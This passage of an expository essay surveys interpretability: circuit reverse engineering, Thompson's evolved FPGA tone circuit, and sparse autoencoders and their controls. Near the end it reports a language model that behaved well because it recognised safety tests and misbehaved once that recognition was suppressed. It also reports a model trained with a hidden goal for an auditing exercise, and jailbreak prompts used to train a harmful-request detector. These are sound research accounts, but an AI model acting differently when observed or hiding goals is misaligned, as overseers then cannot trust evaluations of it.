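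Subramanyan and colleagues also analysed a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 logic elements. They removed more than half of these as redundant parts, such as paired inverters, and the program accounted for 68% of the rest. They knew from the datasheet that the chip had seven cores, and helped the program by using each core's reset wire to divide up the netlist. They also wrote a special search for one structure of more than 12,000 gates because they knew the chip controlled a display.

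Coverage is a generous measure because it counts any gate that belongs to a recognised module, and a gate can fit several. In what appears to be the same arithmetic processor, the carry-following step found 129 adders and subtractors in the first paper and 37 in the second. Each match correctly describes what some gates compute, but the designers may have divided the circuit differently.

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that most research on netlists deals with dividing the gates into modules and naming them. Much less of it is about recovering the procedure that the modules carry out together, and only human experts have interpreted that procedure in the context of the chip's purpose. Many newer methods use neural networks trained on libraries of known circuits. Almost all methods assume a netlist without errors,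 which is unrealistic for a modern chip. They could reproduce the main results of only seven papers, mostly because the data or tools needed to reproduce the others were unpublished.

The gates in real designs can also be heavily interconnected. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes an attempt to reverse-engineer the netlist of an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire by loading a file. More than 5,000 of the netlist's gates formed a single component in which every gate could influence every other. The researchers could locate the arithmetic by searching for carry chains, but they identified the 615 gates of the chip's interfaces by hand.

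### AI agents

In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) removed all names from netlists and asked language-model agents to rewrite the netlists as readable code, with registers, additions and conditions in place of gates. They used a prover to check that the code behaved exactly like the netlist. Since a gate-by-gate copy would pass this check, they counted a rewrite as successful only if it also eliminated more than 60% of the basic logical operations.

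Models given the whole netlist at once succeeded on 6 of 21 combinations of model and circuit. They succeeded on 17 when Efe and colleagues first divided the netlist into "cones". Each cone contains all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related storage cells, such as the digits of one register. The improvement depended on dividing the circuits into pieces that matched how designers organise a chip, not just on making them small. When the researchers cut two circuits into pieces of similar size without regard to registers, every run failed, even with a proof for each piece.

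The models might have memorised public designs, so Efe and colleagues changed the behaviour of one design in four places. A model that had usually recovered the original from the whole netlist failed on the altered version in all five attempts, which suggests it had memorised the original. Working from cones, even a cheaper model recovered the altered version every time.

Two models never recovered a controller of only 111 gates, because duplicated logic survived their clean-up, but a third recovered it in all three runs. Anyone who had tried only the first two might have blamed the circuit. Size still matters, since the largest circuit that the method's final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it recovered that circuit in one run out of four. *RTLREX* (2026), on another such system, also calls reliable recovery across different types of circuit a challenge.

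### How people do it

Experts in this work are few and mostly employed by governments and specialised companies, so researchers know little about how they think. In early laboratory experiments, students with no training worked out simple circuits that controlled an electric light. Becker, Wiesen and colleagues wanted a more realistic task for *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020), so they trained cybersecurity students for 14 weeks and chose eight who had done very well in the exercises. These eight had to remove a watermark, a hidden pattern that proves who owns a design, from a netlist of 4,653 components. Thirty components contained the watermark, and another 20 looked as if they might.

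All eight students succeeded, taking 254 minutes on average. The fastest took 169 minutes, close to the 162 taken by an expert with five years' experience. The students spent 12% of their time finding the candidates and 58% working out which ones held the watermark. They typically inspected a few parts by eye, formed an idea and wrote a short program to test it on the whole netlist.

The slowest student, who took 398 minutes, wrote programs with correct syntax more often than the fastest (73% compared with 47%), so weak programming does not explain the difference in time. The fastest student ran fewer programs, broke the problem into parts, and thought about how to remove the watermark while working out how to read it. The slowest wrote more complicated programs and was stuck for 72 minutes on a problem that delayed the fastest for ten. Students with better working memory, the ability to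 hold and manipulate information in the mind, also tended to finish sooner, but the evidence is weak because only seven students took the memory test and one of them did not fit the pattern.

*REVERSIM* (2023), which describes software for running such studies, mentions a proposal to protect chips by overloading the attacker's mental abilities. If this worked, a circuit that its designer could explain simply could still be hard for others to understand because human memory is limited. Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *I see an IC*, have since added eye tracking and asked participants to think aloud, which should show more directly where people get stuck.

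### What the engineers already knew

All these investigators knew a lot before they began. The students had a paper explaining how the watermark worked. Subramanyan's program contained a library of modules that engineers have used for decades, and language models were trained on a large amount of circuit code. A sceptic could fairly say that they found adders because they already knew chips contain them.

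Two experiments show how much it matters to know what the parts are. Efe and colleagues mislabelled the gate types in a netlist, so that an AND gate might appear as an OR. Simple tests left 379 possible interpretations of a 43-gate circuit. Of the interpretations they tried, the true one gave the shortest code, but only by a small margin, and one model also wrote compact code for false ones. A short description can therefore be wrong if the investigator is mistaken about the parts.

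In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a replacement for a hidden circuit without seeing its wiring. The agents could only send signals to the circuit's pins and observe the response. One agent noticed that a constant input produced one nonzero result in every 1,024 samples. From this and the traffic to the circuit's memory, it concluded that the circuit was splitting signals into frequencies, and it built a replacement that passed every test. In the 324 trials where the agents did not know the circuit's purpose, 51 replacements passed every test, and in all 51 the agent had recognised at least the general type of circuit. But of the 183 trials in which an agent identified the exact type, only 44 ended in a full pass. When the agents were told the purpose and the role of each pin, the total number of full passes was again 51. Recognising what kind of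 circuit it is seems nearly indispensable for this task, but an investigator also needs to design good experiments and build the replacement carefully.

Prior knowledge does not make the engineers' results circular, because a search for adders can find none, and any match must hold for every possible input. Nobody tested the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness this way. The engineers' success is therefore good evidence that the neuroscience methods failed on the 6502 partly for lack of the right concepts.

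Some systems may have no correct mental model to find. Engineers could put adders in their library because other engineers had put adders in chips. Some of the algorithms can group repeated gates without identifying their function, but a person must still work out what each group does. When the search leaves between 7% and 55% of a chip's gates unexplained, engineers can reasonably attribute this to gaps in the library, but only because somebody designed those gates for a purpose.

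## An evolved circuit that nobody designed

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit whose gates nobody had chosen for a purpose. A computer generated random circuits, kept those that did best at a task, varied them and tested them again, for thousands of rounds. Because it selected circuits only by their output, nothing favoured a layout that people could understand, and there was no reason to expect adders, registers or other standard components.

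### Selection on a real chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an FPGA, a rewirable chip. He used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 array of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours with a simple logic function, pass a signal straight across, or do both. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified a complete circuit.

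The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave, which switches abruptly between high and low, from a 10 kHz one. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock, or against a capacitor that charges through a resistor at a known rate, but Thompson supplied neither. A cycle of the faster tone lasts a tenth of a millisecond, and a signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second. The circuit therefore had to distinguish intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the delay of any of its parts, which many people thought was impossible.

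The computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer bred the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias towards high scores, usually by splicing two parents together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. The score had to reward very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed.

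The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, but for more than a thousand generations afterwards, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find "utterly absurd". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the program continue to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The run took two to three weeks.

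### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson traced every route through the final circuit and discarded the cells and wires that could not affect the output, which left about half. A program then clamped cells at random, fixing a cell's output at 0 or 1 and keeping the clamp if the score did not fall. This was a lesion experiment with cumulative damage. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but clamping them all clearly harmed performance, so Thompson checked those cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells.

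A few of the cells that Thompson could not safely clamp, shaded grey in his diagram, had no connected path to the output, so anyone working from a netlist alone would have deleted them. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner did little harm, causing stray pulses in the output or making it change slightly late. Clamping the one at the bottom right badly disrupted the circuit. That cell's own result went nowhere, though two working connections passed across it on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

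### Gates that were not doing logic

The transistors in a logic gate amplify so strongly that almost any input drives the output fully high or fully low. Treating the output as always 1 or 0 is a simplification that holds only if the designer follows certain rules. The most important rule concerns loops, where a gate's output feeds back to its own input. Designers let signals act around a loop only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate settles before its inputs change again.

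Thompson's circuit had many loops and no clock. Its gates could receive new inputs before they had settled, so its behaviour could depend on intermediate voltages and on exactly how long signals took to travel between cells. A table of 1s and 0s omits these details. Thompson instead described the circuit as a dynamical system, in which voltages vary continuously and the state at each moment develops from the state before it. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) called the circuit's structure and dynamics "foreign to conventional design and analysis".

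People avoid designing such circuits because they would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once, whereas they can design a modular circuit one module at a time. The selection procedure needed no equations because it measured what the real chip did.

### The later analysis

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, tried to find out how the circuit worked. They thought the right tools for such circuits were sometimes closer to neuroscience than to electronics, and warned that an evolved system might not divide into parts with separate jobs.

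They first raised the input gradually from 1 kHz to 10 kHz. At frequencies in between, the output flickered between high and low, spending more of its time high as the frequency rose. Because the output was always either high or low, they suspected that digital logic might describe part of the circuit, and they drew the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram. The loops meant that the diagram could not fully describe the circuit, but it did give a clear prediction for when the input is high. In some gates, one input can fix the output regardless of the others, as a 0 does in an AND gate. A high input to the circuit sets off a cascade of such gates, which breaks every loop in two of the circuit's three parts, called A and B. Both should stop changing within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and stay constant until the input falls. The third part, C, contains the loop that supplies the output,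 and it too can settle to a constant value.

Next they sent in single pulses. The output changed only when a pulse ended. It went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, in each case within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference. So the circuit was measuring how long its input stayed high, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But according to the logic diagram, nothing was happening in the circuit during that time.

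Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level during a pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal in every loop while the circuit still worked, and none of these signals changed during a pulse. In case very brief spikes were circulating unseen, they built a spike detector from two cells on the chip, and it detected none.

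A digital simulation never reproduced the behaviour, even with varied delays and added stray capacitance. A copy built from separate small chips with similar relative delays did not work either. These failures suggested that the timing depended on something peculiar to the original silicon.

Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestry. They went back to the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. The circuit it descended from always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell didn't use. This is the best evidence that digital logic was the wrong mental model, since the same logic diagram describes both a circuit that responds to the tones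 and one that doesn't.

Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on how long the pulse lasted. Parts B and C convert this difference in oscillation into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion in detail and could simulate it. The conversion depends critically on the delays along the connections from A to B and C, and every grey cell lies on or beside one of those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells. The grey cells therefore matter because they fine-tune the timing of signals passing by them.

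Thompson and Layzell could not find what stores the length of the pulse. Something in part A must be different after 500 microseconds than after 50, even though no gate switches in between. They ruled out circulating spikes, slow beats between fast oscillations, gates stuck halfway between 0 and 1, and the chip's own heat. They guessed that it was parasitic capacitance. Any two conductors separated by an insulator can hold some charge, whether or not a designer wants them to, and a charge that slowly built up or drained away during the pulse would work as a timer. A later paper by Bird and Layzell, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, still described this as only a possibility.

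Even this incomplete account was useful. A circuit with loops may work for months and then suddenly change its behaviour, and no short test would reveal the danger. Thompson and Layzell could say that such a change was very unlikely in this circuit, because every high half-cycle of the input resets it to the same logic state.

### Other temperatures and other chips

During the run, the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees. At 31 °C the output was steadily high for every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin for both tones. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. These temperature changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched between low and high. At 43 °C the output dropped briefly now and then during the fast tone, and at 23.5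 °C it rose briefly during the slow one. Thompson was not surprised, because the circuit's timing depended entirely on the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

When he loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

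The manufacturer soon discontinued the chip, and most later models had secret configuration formats, so this kind of experiment largely stopped. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revived it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using a modern chip whose format others had worked out. They first loaded a simple hand-made oscillator into four chips of the same model, and its frequency varied by about 6% between them. An oscillator they evolved on one chip was far more sensitive to differences between chips. It produced nothing on two of the others and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. They had not yet recreated the tone circuit.

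### Popular versions

Thompson's circuit is often presented as a machine that nobody understands, which was fair in 1997, when Davidson's magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicone* reported that Thompson did not know how it worked. Eight years after the later analysis, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) still repeated that nobody had "the foggiest notion". It also gives the number of working cells as 37, perhaps by counting the grey ones twice, and claims that disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability. Thompson found 32 working cells, and described severe damage from only one of the grey ones.

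The circuit worked perfectly over a range of ten degrees and went wrong gradually outside it, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, describes it as working only at the laboratory's temperature. The collection also attributes the effect of the unconnected cells to electromagnetic coupling, which was one of two guesses in 1996. Coupling may still be how those cells alter the delays, but nobody has shown this.

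### What is left over

The gap in understanding seems to be mostly a problem of measurement. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of such chips, and attaching a probe could stop the tone circuit from working. The relevant concept was already available, since every electronics student learns about capacitance. The real cause may be an effect nobody listed, but there is no particular sign of one.

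Little evidence supports the view that the mechanism has no short description. Thompson and Layzell's account fits in a paragraph and divides the circuit into three parts, which is more order than they had led readers to expect. However, it fails the test of rebuilding, because neither the simulation nor the copy worked. A full account might also have to include the charges and delays of one particular chip, and would then be partly wrong for the chip next to it. The circuit has only 32 cells, so it is weak evidence about large systems.

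Layzell had more trouble with another set of evolved circuits. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and selected for oscillation at 25 kHz. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how the resulting circuits operated. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate. Some other high-scoring circuits were not oscillators. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Another circuit stopped working whenever someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because its current had been flowing to ground through the instrument. When the researchers added a resistor to the simulation to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. In these two cases, the mistake was to assume that the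 circuit ended at the edge of the board.

Circuits that nobody designed are not always like these. *On Evolvable Hardware*, by Gordon and Bentley, describes how Thompson continued the tone experiment on five chips under different conditions, including temperature and supply voltage, and obtained some robustness in four cases out of five. In a similar experiment, he made a 6 MHz clock signal available but did not require the circuit to use it. The winning circuit did use the clock, and a purely digital simulation matched its behaviour exactly. The circuit was still full of brief stray signals, and a person probably would not have designed it. The tone circuit's strangeness therefore came partly from testing every candidate on the same corner of one chip, where a circuit could rely on the physical quirks of that piece of silicon as well as on digital logic.

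## Sparse autoencoders, and the tests applied when they disappointed

Training a neural network, like Thompson's selection procedure, does not reward a layout that people can follow. But researchers can read every neuron's activation without disturbing the network, and they have found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so calling it a cat neuron would be a mistake much like naming a Donkey Kong transistor. Another, in a small language model, is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls this polysemanticity and attributes it to a shortage of neurons.

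### Three concepts in two neurons

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, because each concept corresponds to a pattern of activation across many neurons and the patterns overlap. Such a pattern is called a direction. Here is a way to fit three concepts into two neurons, whose activations in this example can be negative:

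| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The reading for "cat" measures how much of that concept is present. It is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the cat row. A picture of a cat produces activations of 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for cat and −0.5 for car and boat. If negative readings count as zero, the answer is correct. For a picture with a cat and a car, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are about 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and −1 for boat, which still identifies what is in the picture. But if all three are present, the patterns cancel out and both activations are zero. The scheme therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

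The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so nobody could give it a sensible label. Silencing it would erase "cat" and weaken the other two. If real networks work like this, their contents are orderly, and investigators have been studying the wrong unit because their mental model was wrong. This suggests looking for the directions instead.

Activations of 0.5 and 0.87 fit a cat and a car, each at strength 1. They fit a cat and a car, each at strength 2, plus a boat at strength 1 equally well, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Since the activations are the same in both cases, choosing the description with fewer concepts is an assumption.

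### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations using a few items from a large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The encoder takes the activations from one place in the network, multiplies them by weights, adds a constant to each total and replaces negative results with zero. This produces a much longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary item. The paper uses a dictionary of 73,728 items to describe 2,304 activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

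Each item in the dictionary has a direction, like a row of the table above. The decoder multiplies every direction by that item's strength and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make this total as small as possible:

*loss = squared distance between activations and reconstruction + λ × sum of the item strengths*

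The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty. In the example, a cat and a car, each at strength 1, reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur a penalty of 2λ. The alternative with a boat is just as accurate but incurs a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the shorter description. The researcher chooses λ. If it is zero, nothing discourages long descriptions, and if it is very large, an empty description gives the lowest total loss. Some newer designs, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest items.

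Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they have to work out afterwards what each item means. They collect the passages of text that activate an item most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where else the item will be active.

The early results were impressive. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 items, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A rater who didn't know which were which found the items much easier to interpret than the neurons. Artificially activating an item also changed the model's writing in predictable ways. By 2024, as Korznikov and colleagues recount, researchers had trained autoencoders on the much larger models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But nobody had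 a list of the concepts these models really used, so nobody could check the dictionaries against it.

### Competing with simpler tools

One way around this is to test whether autoencoders help with a task that people already care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared this approach with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are fitted to labelled examples. A probe can find only what someone has decided to look for. They expected a probe that used a few items from an autoencoder's dictionary to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because it would rely on the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples.

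They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

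The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only the best dictionary item couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 items it fitted them, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders were also losing information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on reconstructed activations, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

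In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They focused on difficult conditions where a dictionary of concepts ought to help, including very few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. To avoid picking winners after seeing the test results, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods for each task, then repeated the selection with autoencoder probes added. Adding the probes did not improve average results. The autoencoder probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

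An apparent success shrank in the same way. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probes use every word of a prompt instead of only the last, those probes beat ordinary ones 19.6% of the time. That figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every word.

A dictionary item for "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. The item did not respond to the French phrase at all, so a description such as "mentions of living rooms" was too broad.

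These results are discouraging for anyone building a detector, but they are weaker evidence about whether the dictionaries are correct. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept. In the second case, the autoencoder might have been working properly, and the probe would have found a useful mixture of many other concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also accepted that even a perfect dictionary might give a probe only a slight advantage.

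The dictionaries did help with one task, finding flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a dictionary item for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts well, and discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in two other datasets, but then showed that an ordinary probe could reveal them too.

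A probe can predict and correct a model's errors without explaining them. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that browses websites and sometimes tries to use a button or search box that doesn't exist. This happened in 32.6% of 2,071 actions. Ready-made autoencoders found no interpretable items that explained the errors. A linear probe predicted them with a score of 0.80 before the model had written a word, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors while spoiling 7% of valid actions. But the correction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that they could only partly explain why the model made things up.

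### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a network has one true set of concepts, two autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each item in one dictionary with a partner in the other and measured how similar their directions were (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

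The two dictionaries shared 42% of their items for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 items. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's items still had no counterpart in any other. Many of these items had clear descriptions, so a single run misses things that another would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of what the network uses. The older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more consistent than TopK, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of the older design had found over 90% agreement.

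*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the disagreement between runs is less serious than it seemed. The items that reappear from run to run contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The others each contribute little and mostly respond to rare, superficial features of the text. In artificial data, different runs could recover the same subspace through different individual directions. Similarly, one map of a field might use north and east as its axes and another north-east and north-west, with neither pair more correct than the other.

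If this happens in language models, some of the instability comes from looking for individual concepts where the network has only a plane or a higher-dimensional space. A better autoencoder would not remove that instability, because no set of axes for the space is the correct one. Researchers would have to revise their expectation that every concept has its own direction.

### Negative controls

Hendrycks and Hiscott recount one of the two negative controls for saliency maps that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For this control, Adebayo's team randomised the network layer by layer, starting at the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that, with one common method, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map throughout the process.

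In the other check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with random labels, so it had no real categories to learn. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a handwritten zero. The network classified digits no better than chance, but many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of the zero. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failures to edge detection, which finds outlines in a picture without any network. People had trusted the maps because the outlines seemed to show what a network ought to use.

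Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the first idea to autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, made copies with random weights, and trained autoencoders on both. A language model then described 100 items from each autoencoder and tried to recognise from the descriptions where the items were active. In many cases, especially for the larger models, items from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Random networks can't write a sentence, so a high score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

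The likely reason is that a random network still receives text, and in most of the tests a given word always entered it as the same list of numbers. Random arithmetic scrambles the list but usually leaves different words distinguishable. Heap and colleagues illustrated this with three sparse signals squeezed into two numbers, as in the example of the cat, the car and the boat. The signals still looked separate after passing through a small random network. An autoencoder can therefore find items that respond to a particular word, and these are easy to describe. When the researchers gave words a new random list at every appearance, the descriptions scored close to chance.

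Heap and colleagues blamed the scoring and did not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They also measured how many different words activated each item, which the usual score does not reflect. In trained networks, items from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

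Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, each direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing with a few items, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to information stored in the model.

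The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, which leaves room to learn a good deal. But if tests barely distinguish full training from training under such a severe constraint, passing them doesn't show that a dictionary is correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper inspired by the study of a dead salmon's brain scan, argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than that study did. The salmon researchers could remove their false finding by correcting for the large number of comparisons. In a neural network, a complete record of the computation may fit several explanations, and no statistical correction will show which is right. The paper recommends treating every explanation as a causal claim that needs statistical testing.

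### Positive controls

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They configured four kinds of autoencoder with the total number of directions and the number active at once, information that researchers don't have for a real network.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and one of them found only three out of 3,200. Yet those three designs accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would have taken as a good sign. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

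This is the clearest evidence that the method is at fault, because the data had a simple description of the kind autoencoders are designed to find, and most of them did not find it. In an easier artificial test, Heap and colleagues recovered nearly all the directions when they chose the sparsity penalty well. TopK's success is also a problem for using agreement between runs as a measure of correctness, since Paulo and Belrose found that TopK was less consistent between runs than the older designs.

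Artificial activations test only whether a method can find directions, because no network computes anything with them. To test whether a method can explain a computation, researchers build networks with known algorithms. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models, without any training. The program is therefore the correct explanation of the network. But these weights are much tidier than those of a trained network, and a method might work on them only because they are tidy.

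InterpBench, a collection from 2024, deals with this by training networks to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, a program copies internal activations from one input's run into another's and penalises the network unless its answer changes as it would under the algorithm. It also penalises the network if parts that should play no role affect the answer. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network. If a method fails on these networks, investigators can't blame the lack of an explanation. A success is harder to extend to large language models, because these networks follow algorithms that someone was able to write down.

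For larger models, researchers can know the answer to a narrower question. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. The paper counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. This test is more realistic than sorting a list, but it checks only whether a method can find one planted fact, not whether it can explain the whole network.

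### What researchers made of the failure

Some researchers want to repair the method. Korznikov's artificial data and the loss of information in reconstructions give them definite faults to work on. One recent design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to help with a known fault, in which a specific item, such as one for the word "lion", stops a more general one from activating when it should. So far, repairs have not made autoencoders much more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement in probing that could easily have been due to chance. In November 2026 Aghzal and colleagues were still asking for better methods. They suspected that autoencoders trained on ordinary text miss concepts that matter when a model carries out a task over many steps.

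Others changed the goal. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. The team, led by Neel Nanda, had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but came to think that these measurements had taught it little. In December 2025 it explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a practical task that would show real progress, trying the simplest method first, and adding complexity only if that method fails.

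Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared never to misbehave, but it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with that recognition, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this simple technique, which required little understanding of the model. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and says it can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed.

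*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay published the same month by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing to seek a full explanation. It compares practical fixes to changing a program's settings at random until it works. People who don't know why a fix works won't know when it will stop working, and future models may be very different from present ones. The essay points to progress with new networks trained to have few connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. In the sparser networks, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. These networks are specially built, though, and the essay's suggestion that the technique will extend to existing ones is only a guess. The essay also acknowledges that every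 current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, and that full understanding "might not even be possible".

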